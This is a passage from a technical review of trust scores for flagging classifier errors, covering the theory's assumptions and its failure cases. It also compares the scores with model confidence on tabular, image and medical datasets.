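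The proof starts from the Hausdorff distance. If two sets are within $\epsilon_n$ of each other, the distances from any input to them differ by at most $\epsilon_n$. So the numerator of the trust score is at least $b-\epsilon_n$, its denominator is at most $a+\epsilon_n$, and

$$\xi \ge \frac{b-\epsilon_n}{a+\epsilon_n} = \frac{b}{a} - \frac{\epsilon_n}{a+\epsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a}+1\right)$$

If the score is below the first cutoff in the theorem, this inequality implies that the true ratio $b/a$ is below $1-\gamma$. By the margin assumption, some other class is then more probable than the predicted one, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not have made this prediction. The second half swaps the roles of $a$ and $b$ to show that the predicted class is closer than the nearest other class by the required ratio. The remaining classes are at least as far away as that other class, so the predicted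 class is the most probable.

For example, let $a=3$, $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$. With an estimation error of 0.1, the cutoff for disagreement is 0.76 and the score must lie between 0.29 and 0.38, so the theorem identifies the disagreement. With an error of 1, the cutoff falls to 0.47 while the score could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the same disagreement might go undetected.

The guarantee holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once, because the only randomness is in the training data used for the score. For example, a hospital could compare several networks, including ones trained on the same scans, without weakening the guarantee.

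But the hospital could not use the theorem to choose a threshold, because the theorem's thresholds depend on $\gamma$, the true distances and the estimation error, none of which the hospital knows. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) restates the theorem with a single unspecified threshold that depends on the data. This version is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the threshold changes from one input to the next.

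### When the assumptions fail

Theorem 4 relies heavily on the margin assumption, which concerns the chosen distance as much as the data. Changing the units of one feature changes the distances but not the Bayes-optimal classifier. In the worked example from the previous section, recording one coordinate in millimetres raised the score from 0.37 to 0.87. With $\gamma=0.2$ and negligible estimation error, the theorem implies that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal one when the score is 0.37, but implies nothing when it is 0.87. If a change of units moved a score from 0.37 to 2, the theorem would imply both disagreement and agreement, so the assumption would have to be false for at least one choice of units. In high dimensions, distances to all classes tend to be nearly equal, and then few scores are extreme enough for the theorem to imply either.

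Rare classes can also break the assumption. Suppose 99% of patients are healthy and 1% are sick, and a blood marker is normally distributed in each group, with standard deviation 1 and mean 0 for the healthy and 4 for the sick. If the high-density sets contain the central 90% of each group, the healthy set ends at 1.645 and the sick set begins at 2.355. A reading of 3 is inside the sick set and well outside the healthy one, so the margin assumption requires sickness to be more probable, whatever the value of $\gamma$. But about 64% of patients with that reading are healthy, because the healthy group is so much larger.

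But the patient is probably healthy. A reading of 3 is about 55 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, but there are 99 healthy patients for every sick one, so the probability that the patient is healthy is about 64%. With plenty of data, the prediction "healthy" gets a trust score near zero, even though the Bayes-optimal classifier would make the same prediction. The filter handles each class separately, so the sizes of the high-density sets do not reflect how common the classes are. This matters for the hospital because many of the diseases it screens for are rare.

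Under the conditions of Theorem 3, any input that lies off all the manifolds must be noise, so the margin assumption requires each class's noise to be concentrated near that class's manifold. The assumption fails for noise that looks the same in every class, which is perhaps the most natural kind. For example, if faulty scans look the same whatever the patient's condition, distance doesn't help predict their labels, and the best guess for all of them is the most common class.

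Theorem 4 also requires alpha to be larger than the noise share in every class, but nobody knows those shares in advance. A larger alpha is safer, though it removes more genuine data. Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter in their image experiments, which amounts to setting alpha to zero, a value the theorem does not allow. Without a filter, every noise point stays, so the Hausdorff error is at least the distance from the true set to the farthest noise point. More data cannot reduce that error and may increase it by adding more distant outliers. Google's program and Alibi also skip the filter by default, so they have the same problem.

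The mismatch probably matters less for clean data. If a class has no noise, all its points belong to the true region, and the only error comes from how well they cover it. One step in the proof of Theorem 1 bounds this coverage error by a multiple of roughly $(\log n/n)^{1/D}$, which shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2D}$. So an unfiltered trust score could plausibly have its own guarantee on clean data, but Jiang and colleagues do not give one.

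The theorems have a more serious gap where classes overlap. If an input lies inside the true high-density sets of two classes, both distances are zero and their ratio is undefined. A program still returns a number because the nearest stored points are a small distance away, but chance largely determines which class has the nearest one. Suppose the two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40% throughout a small neighbourhood. In about 40% of large unfiltered training sets, the nearest point belongs to the second class, so a correct preference for the first class gets a score below 1, and collecting more data does not change this.

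### Why agreement is not correctness

Even if every assumption holds, Theorem 4 concerns agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, not correctness. Suppose an input has a 60% probability of belonging to class A and a 40% probability of belonging to class B. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts A, so a network that agrees with it is wrong 40% of the time, when a network that predicts B would be right. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that the score can predict misclassification, only that it can identify unreasonable decisions.

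Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, split the chance of error into two parts. The Bayes risk is the chance of error that even the best classifier would have, and the excess risk is whatever the actual classifier adds. In the example, the Bayes risk is 40% for either prediction, and the excess risk is zero for A and 20% for B. Theorem 4 can be used to detect that the excess risk is positive, but it gives no information about the Bayes risk. Rabanser and Papernot make a similar split for systems that accept only some predictions. They separate label noise among the accepted inputs from the classifier's departures from Bayes-optimal behaviour, and they count ranking mistakes as a further source of loss.

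The ranking is what matters to someone deciding which predictions to accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that for any fixed classifier, the best strategy is to accept the predictions with the lowest chance of error given the input. This is true whether the user wants the lowest error rate at a given acceptance rate or the most acceptances at a given error rate. An ideal score would therefore put the following predictions in the order shown:

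| Class probabilities, predicted class first | Agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier? | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | yes | 1% |
| 60%, 40% | yes | 40% |
| 49%, 51% | no | 51% |
| 35%, 33%, 32% | yes | 65% |

A user who knew only whether each prediction agrees could not separate the first two and would wrongly prefer the last to the third. Actual trust scores vary continuously and may do better. Kaur and colleagues expect the network to rank the true class higher when the trust score is higher, but whether it does is an empirical question. Theorem 4 covers only whether a score passes a cutoff, so it does not show that a score of 5 is better than a score of 3.

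The distinction matters more for some tasks than for others. Kaur and colleagues note that agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier helps to identify correct predictions when that classifier has a low error rate, and they regard image classification as a problem in which the image essentially determines the label. A clear photograph of a cat leaves little doubt about the label, but two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, so a reasonable prediction about one of them can still be wrong.

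### Later theory with weaker assumptions

No theory can avoid assumptions entirely. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that intervals for the probability of a label cannot be shorter than a certain length if they must be valid for any data distribution. For example, if no input occurs twice, a dataset in which every patient has a 60% chance of disease looks the same as one in which each patient's scan fully determines the diagnosis and 60% of the scans are of sick patients. We can only tell the two apart by assuming some link between nearby inputs.

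A vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours can also provide that link, without a ratio of distances. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives conditions under which this vote agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier at a given input. The exceptions are inputs on the decision boundary or in a band around it. The band's width depends on how close the neighbours have to be and how certain the agreement has to be.

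Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, went further by letting the number of neighbours vary. For a two-class problem, their rule expands a ball around the input until the labels inside clearly favour one class, and returns a question mark if that never happens. They object to the usual smoothness conditions, such as the one on $\beta$ in Theorem 1, because nobody can check them from a sample.

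Their own guarantee depends on a quantity called the advantage of an input. If the labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the advantage is the largest value of $p\gamma^2$ for which a ball around the input contains a share $p$ of the data and has an average label of at least $\gamma$ in the direction of the more probable class. Every smaller ball must have an average label of the same sign. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the margin in Theorem 4.) Once the training set is larger than one over the advantage, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the rule probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier on that input.

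This covers the overlapping regions that Theorem 4 leaves out. If the classes have probabilities of 60% and 40% throughout a ball containing a tenth of the data, the average label is 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.004, and one over that bound is 250. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, one over the bound is about 16. Noisier regions therefore need more data, but the rule eventually predicts the more likely class there, and under mild conditions almost every input without an exact tie has a positive advantage. A user could compare a network's prediction with this rule's answer instead of computing a trust score. This would still be a check on agreement, though, and the advantage, like the margin, is unknown in practice.

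Kotelevskii and colleagues aim at correctness instead. They estimate the class probabilities from nearby training points, giving closer points more weight, and add an allowance that grows where data are sparse. The user sets a penalty for rejecting a prediction, as a fraction of the penalty for an error, and the method rejects any input whose estimated risk of error exceeds that fraction. With a rejection penalty of 0.25 and enough data, it would reject the input with probabilities of 60% and 40%, because even the best prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong. They proved that the expected penalty approaches the lowest possible one as the data grow, but not how fast. The theorem covers their own nearest-points classifier, not a separate neural network, though in their test on CIFAR-100 the two made the same prediction for 97.5% of images.

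Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, proposed a score that closely resembles the trust score but groups the training points differently. They separate the points that the classifier gets right from those that it gets wrong. Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the distances from the input to the $k$th nearest point in each group. Their score is

$$\log v_k - \log u_k = \log \frac{v_k}{u_k}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, justifies Heng and Soh's score. When the hypotheses are that a prediction is right and that it is wrong, the best score is the density of right predictions at the input divided by the density of wrong ones. A nearest-neighbour density estimate is inversely proportional to the distance raised to the power of the dimension, so the ratio of densities increases with $v_k/u_k$. Heng and Soh proved that their score becomes optimal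 as both groups grow, provided that $k$ also grows but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of each group's size.

This avoids the margin assumption and targets correctness directly, but needs many examples of errors. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 250 errors on 5,000 points, and one that fits its training data perfectly makes none on that data, so its user would need other labelled data. Heng and Soh acknowledge that the conditions may be hard to meet with a finite sample.

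The same density argument suggests how to extend trust scores to overlapping classes. Suppose the score uses the $k$th nearest point of each class, as Alibi allows, with no filter and a slowly growing $k$. For two classes, it then approaches

$$\left(\frac{P(\text{predicted class} \mid x)}{P(\text{other class} \mid x)}\right)^{1/d}$$

This version also accounts for how common each class is, because a larger class has more points and they tend to be closer. In the blood-marker example, the score for "healthy" would approach 1.8 instead of falling near zero. But the exponent compresses the scores as the dimension rises. A prediction with a 99% chance of being right would score about 10 in two dimensions but only 1.6 in ten dimensions, so a small error in the distances could hide the difference between a safe prediction and a doubtful one.

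## Do trust scores find errors on tabular data?

Tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications, usually have far fewer features than images have pixels. The error bounds in the previous section shrink faster in low dimensions, so trust scores should do well here. They beat confidence on all five datasets in their first experiments, but on slightly fewer than half of the 121 datasets in a later test.

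### Five datasets in 2018

Jiang and colleagues tested trust scores on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small machine-learning problems. On each dataset they used a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and logistic regression (which uses a weighted sum of the features). In each run they split the data at random into two halves with the same mix of classes, fitted the trust score on one half and evaluated it on the other. They plotted averages over 20 runs.

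The plots show precision at each percentile of the score. At the 80th percentile, for example, the curve gives the share of correct predictions among the top-scoring fifth. This is the risk-coverage curve with accuracy in place of the error rate. If a classifier is 90% accurate, a perfect score would reach 100% precision at the 10th percentile, because all the errors would lie below it. A second set of plots starts from the lowest scores and gives the share of errors among them.

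There were two baselines. One was the classifier's confidence, and the other was the 1-nearest-neighbour ratio, which ignores the classifier's prediction:

$$\frac{\text{distance to the closest class}}{\text{distance to the second-closest class}}$$

Suppose an input is at distance 1 from class A and 3 from class B. The ratio is 1/3 whatever the classifier predicts, while the trust score is 3 if it predicts A and 1/3 if it predicts B. Without filtering, the trust score is one over the ratio whenever the classifier picks the closest class, so the two measures give different information only when it picks another class. Comparing them shows whether checking the prediction helps, or whether knowing that an input lies near a boundary between classes is enough.

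The trust score had higher precision than both baselines across the datasets and classifiers. Its precision also generally rose with the percentile, while many of the baseline curves did not. With those baselines, a user who set a stricter cutoff could end up with a larger share of errors. Jiang and colleagues published only plots, so the size of the average advantage is unknown.

A reviewer for NIPS (2018) objected that the percentiles seemed to come from the test set. This doesn't affect which score ranks predictions better, but a hospital has to fix its threshold before new patients arrive, so it may refer more or fewer cases than it planned.

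Another reviewer found the plots persuasive and noted that, with two classes, a better score could also make the classifier more accurate. If more than half of the lowest-scoring predictions are wrong, switching them to the other class corrects more errors than it introduces. So a very large advantage on a two-class problem may mean that the classifier itself needs improvement.

### A test on 125 datasets

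Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, ran a much wider comparison on 125 UCI datasets. They standardised every feature and randomly split each dataset ten times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units and applied every method to it. They computed trust scores using Google's program with its default settings, which leave out the density filter.

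Their own method, RED, trains a Gaussian process (a model that gives an uncertainty with each estimate) to predict the correction that would bring the network's confidence to 1 when its prediction is right and to 0 when it is wrong. RED then adds the predicted correction to the confidence.

Eight methods were ranked on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank. By AUPR-Error, the average ranks were 1.49 for RED, 3.06 for confidence and 3.86 for trust scores. The order was the same by AUROC. The trust score's rank varied the most, with a standard deviation of 2.50 compared with 0.92 for confidence. It was the best method on several datasets and the worst on others.

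RED was significantly better than confidence on 90 datasets and significantly worse on none. It was significantly better than trust scores on 49 and significantly worse on 17. No other method in the main comparison significantly beat RED on more than five datasets. RED starts from the network's confidence and usually stays close to it, so its 17 losses to trust scores suggest that distances sometimes reveal errors that a correction to confidence misses.

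Qiu and Miikkulainen report results for individual datasets but did not count how often trust scores beat confidence. In those results, the trust score had the higher AUPR-Error on about 55 of 121 datasets, excluding four where the network made no errors or a class had too few examples. The gap in AUPR-Error was more than ten percentage points on about 45 datasets, and each score did better on roughly half of those.

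| Dataset | Rows | Features | Classes | Trust score | Confidence | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel (spoken vowels) | 990 | 11 | 11 | 86.5% | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 20,000 | 16 | 26 | 78.4% | 45.9% | 49.3% |
| Semeion (handwritten digits) | 1,593 | 256 | 10 | 69.8% | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Landsat (land types in satellite images) | 6,435 | 36 | 6 | 55.1% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
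| Adult (high or low income) | 48,842 | 14 | 2 | 32.8% | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| Vehicle (outlines of vehicles) | 846 | 18 | 4 | 30.4% | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Nursery (applications to nursery schools) | 12,960 | 8 | 5 | 7.0% | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Musk-2 (whether a molecule is a musk) | 6,598 | 166 | 2 | 6.4% | 33.9% | 37.1% |

The table gives AUPR-Error, whose chance level is the network's error rate, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

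Some of the 55 wins mean little. The Trains dataset has ten rows, which leaves two for testing in each run. On Titanic, the trust score wins because of how the metric handles ties. That dataset records only each person's class, age group and sex, so many survivors and victims have identical records. For these records, Google's program computes a distance of zero to both classes and gives a score of zero, which puts most of the errors in one large tie for the lowest score.

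AUPR-Error uses a straight line from 100% precision to the precision of the tied group, which is about 20%. The area under that line is about 60%, even though the score has separated almost no errors from correct predictions. Because the usual area can be too optimistic, Qiu and Miikkulainen also report average precision, which does not use this line. By that measure, the trust score gets 20% on Titanic and confidence gets 31%. Over all the datasets, the trust score's wins fall to about 50.

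### Features, rows and classes

Qiu and Miikkulainen describe poor performance on high-dimensional data as the main limitation of trust scores. Their tabular results do not show this. The trust score beat confidence on 11 of the 18 datasets with more than 50 features, and on 44 of the 103 with fewer. The number of classes is a much better guide, as the share of datasets on which the trust score won by AUPR-Error shows:

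| Datasets | Two to five classes | Six or more classes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 of 89 | 25 of 32 |
| Up to 50 features | 26 of 80 | 18 of 23 |
| More than 50 features | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Fewer than 5,000 rows | 28 of 76 | 19 of 26 |
| 5,000 rows or more | 2 of 13 | 6 of 6 |

With six or more classes, the trust score won on 78% of the datasets, whether they had few features or many. Having more rows did not help in general either, though the contrast between few and many classes was sharper among the largest datasets. The cut-off of six classes was not chosen in advance, so the contrast may be less clear on new data.

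The Waveform and Waveform-noise datasets come close to a controlled test of the number of features. The classification problem is the same, but Waveform-noise adds 19 features of pure noise. With them, the trust score's AUPR-Error fell only from 32.7% to 31.8%, while confidence's fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. Irrelevant features do make distances less informative, but they don't explain why the trust score did worse than confidence here.

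The number of classes is probably not the direct cause either. The Cardiotocography data, from fetal heart rate recordings, have one set of labels with ten classes and another with three. The trust score clearly lost on the ten-class labels (39.4% against 48.6%) and roughly tied on the three-class labels (37.7% against 37.2%), the opposite of the general pattern.

The kind of task is a more likely explanation. Many of the datasets with six or more classes involve recognising letters, digits, leaves or land types. In these tasks, the features nearly determine the label, and examples of a class tend to resemble one another. Many of the two-class datasets involve predicting income, illness or bad loans, where people with similar records have different outcomes. The classes overlap, so the nearest point is a poor guide to the label.

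The shape of the classes matters too. Twonorm and Ringnorm are artificial datasets, each with 7,400 rows, 20 features and two classes. The trust score did better on Twonorm (39.4% against 34.5%) and worse on Ringnorm (26.9% against 32.9%). In Twonorm, the classes are two equally wide clouds of points with different centres, so the closer class is usually the right one. In Ringnorm, one cloud is twice as wide as the other and surrounds it. A point in the wide cloud is typically about 12.6 units from another point in that cloud, but only about 10.2 units from a point in the narrow one. Correct predictions of the wide class can therefore get low trust scores.

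These results suggest that the trust score does well when a nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate on the task. Neither study reports that classifier's accuracy, but anyone with labelled data can measure it before relying on the score.

### How much weight the 2018 result can bear

If the trust score wins on 55 of 121 datasets, it would win on all of five randomly chosen ones only about 2% of the time. If the five were recognition tasks and it won at the 78% rate for datasets with six or more classes, it would win on all of them about 29% of the time. So the choice of datasets could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

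The results may also differ because Jiang and colleagues filtered the training data and tuned alpha for each dataset, while Qiu and Miikkulainen did neither. Filtering might have improved the trust score's results on some datasets with noisy labels, but nobody has repeated Qiu and Miikkulainen's larger comparison with it. That comparison is still the better guide to how the trust score will perform on an unfamiliar table, at least with the released program's default settings and a small neural network.

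### The classifier matters as well

Xiong and colleagues compared the trust score with confidence on three UCI datasets, using three classifiers, while testing their own method, NeighborAgg. The table gives the AUROC of the trust score first and of confidence second, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | Letter | Landsat | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | **95.8%** / 85.3% | **91.6%** / 88.1% | 61.6% / **65.2%** |
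| Random forest | 91.0% / **93.9%** | 88.5% / **90.3%** | 59.7% / **68.9%** |
| Neural network | 88.5% / **90.7%** | **88.1%** / 84.4% | 60.2% / **69.0%** |

The trust score won three of the nine comparisons. Two of those were with logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes. It misclassifies letters that a nearest-neighbour search would get right, so distances can reveal many of those errors. The trust score lost on all three datasets with a random forest, which can follow the data much more closely. It also lost with every classifier on credit-card default, a two-class problem in which similar customers often behave differently.

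Even the trust score's win with a neural network on Landsat is doubtful. Temperature scaling raised the AUROC of confidence from 84.4% to 87.1%, a much bigger effect than Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100. The rescaled confidence had an AUPR-Error of 46%, compared with 42% for the trust score. A fair test on data with many classes should therefore include rescaled confidence as a baseline.

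The two studies' results on Letter also conflict. With Qiu and Miikkulainen's neural network, the trust score had an AUPR-Error of 78%, compared with 46% for confidence. With Xiong and colleagues' network, the trust score had 32% and confidence had 40%. The networks were different, and Jiang and colleagues had already seen the trust score's advantage shrink as a network became more accurate. A result for one classifier may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same dataset.

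No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare trust scores with confidence on tabular data. Kaur and colleagues used trust scores in 2025, but on the image collections ImageNet and Places365. None of the three tabular studies tested gradient-boosted trees, which are now a common choice for tabular data. The closest model tested was the random forest, and its results give little reason to expect trust scores to beat the confidence of a well-tuned tree model.

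## Do trust scores find errors in image classifiers?

Trust scores have usually ranked predictions on images worse than confidence does. They did clearly better only on handwritten digits with a very small network, and on photographs they do worse by enough for a user to notice. Jiang and colleagues reported this weakness in the paper that introduced the method.

### The first tests

Jiang and colleagues tested trust scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image. The networks classified 99.1% of the test images correctly on MNIST, 95.5% on SVHN, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. To compute the trust score, they compared images by the activations near the end of each network instead of by their pixels.

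They concluded that on data like these the trust score may bring "little or no improvement" over confidence. They called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result" and showed its plots only in the appendix. But CIFAR-100 provides the most evidence per image tested, because its network made about 2,950 errors on 10,000 test images. The MNIST network made only 93, so a few digits could change the shape of the MNIST curves.

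The plots also give the trust score a small advantage because they show one curve for each of three sets of activations, and a reader can pick the best after seeing the results. A hospital would have to choose a set before new scans arrive. The abstract's claim that trust scores consistently outperform confidence therefore fits the tabular experiments, and the paper's conclusion limits the claim to data of low to medium dimension.

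### Digits and small photographs

Corbière and colleagues reported numbers for the comparison in 2019. They followed the network designs of Jiang and colleagues for the same four image collections, and added a tiny network with a single hidden layer for MNIST and a network that labels road scenes from the CamVid dataset. They computed trust scores with Google's program.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) later reported averages over five runs for the digits and small photographs. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), gave the same averages and added CamVid. Each cell below gives the trust score first and confidence second.

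| Dataset and network | Approximate error rate | AUPR-Error, 2019 | AUPR-Error, five-run average | AUROC, five-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 2% | **52.2%** / 37.7% | **52.1%** / 47.3% | **97.4%** / 97.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1% | **35.9%** / 35.1% | 33.5% / **36.1%** | 98.2% / **98.5%** |
| SVHN, convolutional | 5% | 43.3% / **48.2%** | 44.8% / **46.2%** | 92.7% / **92.9%** |
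| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9% | 38.1% / **45.4%** | 41.8% / **48.4%** | 87.9% / **91.2%** |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33% | 66.8% / **72.0%** | 66.8% / **71.3%** | 84.4% / **85.9%** |
| CamVid, SegNet | not reported | 20.4% / **48.5%** | 20.4% / **48.5%** | 68.3% / **84.4%** |

The error rates are estimates. Corbière and colleagues reported the average error rate over all cut-offs and how far that average exceeds the one a perfect ordering would give. The difference between these two numbers depends only on how many errors the classifier makes.

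The most favorable image result for trust scores is from 2019, when they beat confidence by 14.5 percentage points on the tiny MNIST network. In a later test with five runs, the lead was only about 5 points. The trust score's result hardly changed, but the result for confidence rose by almost 10 points, even though the five runs typically differed by less than 2. Chance variation in training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, and the later figure is safer to use.

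The two scores have nearly the same AUROC on that network. AUPR-Error gives more weight to the lowest-ranked predictions, so the trust score probably put more errors at the very bottom of the ranking but missed others higher up. That could suit someone who has time to check only a few digits, but it would help less in a system that refers a large share of its cases.

With a convolutional network on the same digits, even this advantage disappeared. The trust score led by 0.8 points in 2019 but trailed by 2.6 points over five runs. Individual runs varied by more than that, so the result is best treated as a tie. The difference between the two MNIST networks resembles the tabular results, where trust scores did best with logistic regression and worse with classifiers that could fit the data more closely.

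The deficit on SVHN is also small, but the deficits on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are several times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a trust score threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions also accepts 54% of the errors, compared with 49% for a confidence threshold. That is about 45 more errors on the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, the shares are 72% and 67%, a difference of about 175 errors.

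Averaging over all cut-offs gives a similar result. The error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 predictions was 1.8% with the trust score and 1.3% with confidence. Both VGG-16 networks made somewhat more errors than the ones Jiang and colleagues used, so the trust score did not have unusually few errors to find.

The main text of the 2019 paper does not name the feature layer used for the trust score, and another layer might have given a better result. But Jiang and colleagues tried several layers and still found little or no gain, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain all of the deficit.

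### Could another score have found more of the errors?

Corbière and colleagues showed that the classifier's confidence, which narrowly beat the trust score, misses errors that another method can catch. They trained ConfidNet, a small additional network that takes the classifier's internal activations and estimates the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The true class is unknown for a new image, so ConfidNet has to learn to make this estimate from labelled examples.

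Averaged over five runs, ConfidNet had a higher AUPR-Error than both confidence and the trust score on all six networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 53.7%, about 5 points above confidence and 12 above the trust score. Part of that gain came from giving ConfidNet its own copy of the classifier's feature layers and training the copy further. When Corbière left the layers unchanged, ConfidNet still reached 50.2% on CIFAR-10, so the original activations held some information about errors that neither confidence nor the trust score used. They apparently held very little on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet with unchanged layers got 71.3%, the same as confidence.

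Unlike a trust score, ConfidNet has to be trained and needs examples of errors, which makes it harder to use. Still, a lack of any trace of the errors inside the network cannot explain the trust score's poor results on CIFAR-10.

### Road scenes, one pixel at a time

The largest deficit in the table, on CamVid, is also the hardest to interpret. SegNet labels every pixel of a road scene with one of 11 classes, such as road, building or pedestrian. Each pixel is a separate prediction with its own trust score, and each training pixel is a possible neighbour. At Corbière's resolution of 360 by 480, one image has 172,800 pixels and a hundred images have more than 17 million.

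Searching that many points took too much computation, so Corbière and colleagues kept a small, random percentage of the pixels in each training and test image. Scoring fewer test pixels makes the result noisier but does not favour either score. Storing fewer training pixels matters more, because the best match for a test pixel may be among those discarded. This is a greater risk for classes that cover only a small part of the road scene, because they have few training pixels to begin with.

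Confidence did not have this disadvantage, because the network computes it for every pixel anyway. An AUROC of 68% against 84% is realistic for a user with limited computing power, but it does not measure how well the trust score would have ranked the pixels with all the training data.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues ran the test most similar to the earlier hospital examples. They compared nine scores on six medical datasets, including one of chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia. They computed the trust score from the penultimate layer of each network.

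| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Classes | Trust score, in their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Organs in abdominal CT scans | 28 × 28 | 11 | Good |
| PathMNIST | Tissue from the colon | 28 × 28 | 9 | Good |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells under a microscope | 28 × 28 | 8 | Significantly worse |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound scans | 224 × 224 | 3 | Good |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-rays | 224 × 224 | 2 | Significantly worse |
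| EyePACS | Photographs of the retina | 512 × 512 | 2 | Good |

Bernhardt and colleagues used the same architecture and regularisation (measures that limit overfitting) throughout and trained each network five times, to limit the effect of differences between classifiers. They judged the scores by AUROC and by how many errors the user accepts along with 80% of the correct predictions.

No score consistently beat confidence. That includes ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks and need several times as much computation, and ConfidNet, whose wins on digits and small photographs did not generally carry over. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, and again found no score that consistently beat confidence.

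The trust score kept up with the other scores on four datasets but clearly did badly on TissueMNIST and the chest X-rays. The four better results are not evidence that it reliably improves on confidence. Bernhardt and colleagues presented the results as plots, which show the direction of each difference more clearly than its size.

To look for a reason why the trust score failed on two datasets, the researchers mapped the penultimate layer with t-SNE, which places points from many dimensions on a flat page and tries to keep neighbours together. The classes were less well separated on those two datasets than on the others. The observation is plausible, but it comes from looking at six maps, and t-SNE can make groups appear closer together or farther apart than they are.

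Image size was a poor predictor of how well the trust score worked. The score did well on retinal photographs with over 260,000 pixels and badly on images of kidney cells with 784. Bernhardt and colleagues used the same network design, ResNet-18, for OrganAMNIST, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, whose images are all the same size, but its accuracy varied. The network classified 90% of the organ images and 84% of the colon images correctly, but only 66% of the kidney cells.

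Some of the six results deserve more weight than others. BUSI has 780 scans, and 20% of them were used for testing. At 74% accuracy, the classifier makes about 40 errors on the test scans, too few to tell two similar scores apart. EyePACS has 42,670 test images and gives a much firmer result. PathMNIST's training and test images come from different clinical centres, so its result shows that a trust score built on one hospital's images can remain useful at another, at least when the images are of the same kind.

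For the two datasets with only two classes, Bernhardt and colleagues chose a cut-off probability instead of having the network always predict the more probable class. For the X-rays, they set the cut-off for reporting pneumonia so that the network would wrongly flag 20% of the healthy scans in a separate validation set. A scan can then be labelled "pneumonia" at a probability of, say, 30%, and its confidence is also 30%. This is realistic, because hospitals often accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer patients. It also means that many of the errors are false alarms that the cut-off was chosen to allow, and these are easy to detect by their low confidence.

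The X-ray result gives a hospital good reason not to replace confidence with a trust score when checking a pneumonia classifier, and to test both on its own scans. None of the scores was close to perfect. On most of the datasets, a user who accepted 80% of the correct predictions would also accept a large share of the errors.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of image classifiers have tested several measures related to the trust score. The simplest is the distance to the centroid of the predicted class, which Gogulapati tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network was 92.9% accurate and made 708 errors on the test set. For detecting these errors, confidence had an AUROC of 92.3%, and centroid distance had 82.2%.

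Centroid distance lacks the comparison with other classes that defines a trust score. Suppose two images are each at a distance of 1 from the centroid of their predicted class, but the nearest other centroid is 5 away from the first image and 1.05 away from the second. Centroid distance is the same for both predictions, but a trust score based on centroids would be 5 for the first and 1.05 for the second. Gogulapati states that centroid distance is not a trust score and chose it for its simplicity. In the five-run averages of Corbière and colleagues, the trust score trailed confidence on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points of AUROC, compared with 10 for centroid distance. The networks were different, but the gap suggests that centroid distance is a poor substitute for a trust score.

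Gogulapati also tested whether distance could improve on scores taken from the network's output. Entropy, one of these scores, measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. A logistic regression on confidence and entropy had an AUROC of 92.4%. Adding distance as a third input lowered it to 88.1%.

The drop is as much evidence about this way of combining scores as about whether distance is harmful. The regression could have given the third input a weight of zero. It did not because it was fitted to estimate the probability of an error on 1,000 images, only 76 of which were misclassified, and the weights that do this best are not necessarily the ones that best rank new images. The experiment also used only one dataset and one trained network.

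The loss still had practical consequences. Gogulapati set thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. When 1,000 labelled images were used to set the threshold, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-input score accepted 80.6%. With the three-input score, a person would have to check about 420 more images out of 10,000, and the error rate among accepted images was slightly higher (2.2% compared with 2.1%). With 250 labelled images, no threshold for the three-input score met the guarantee.

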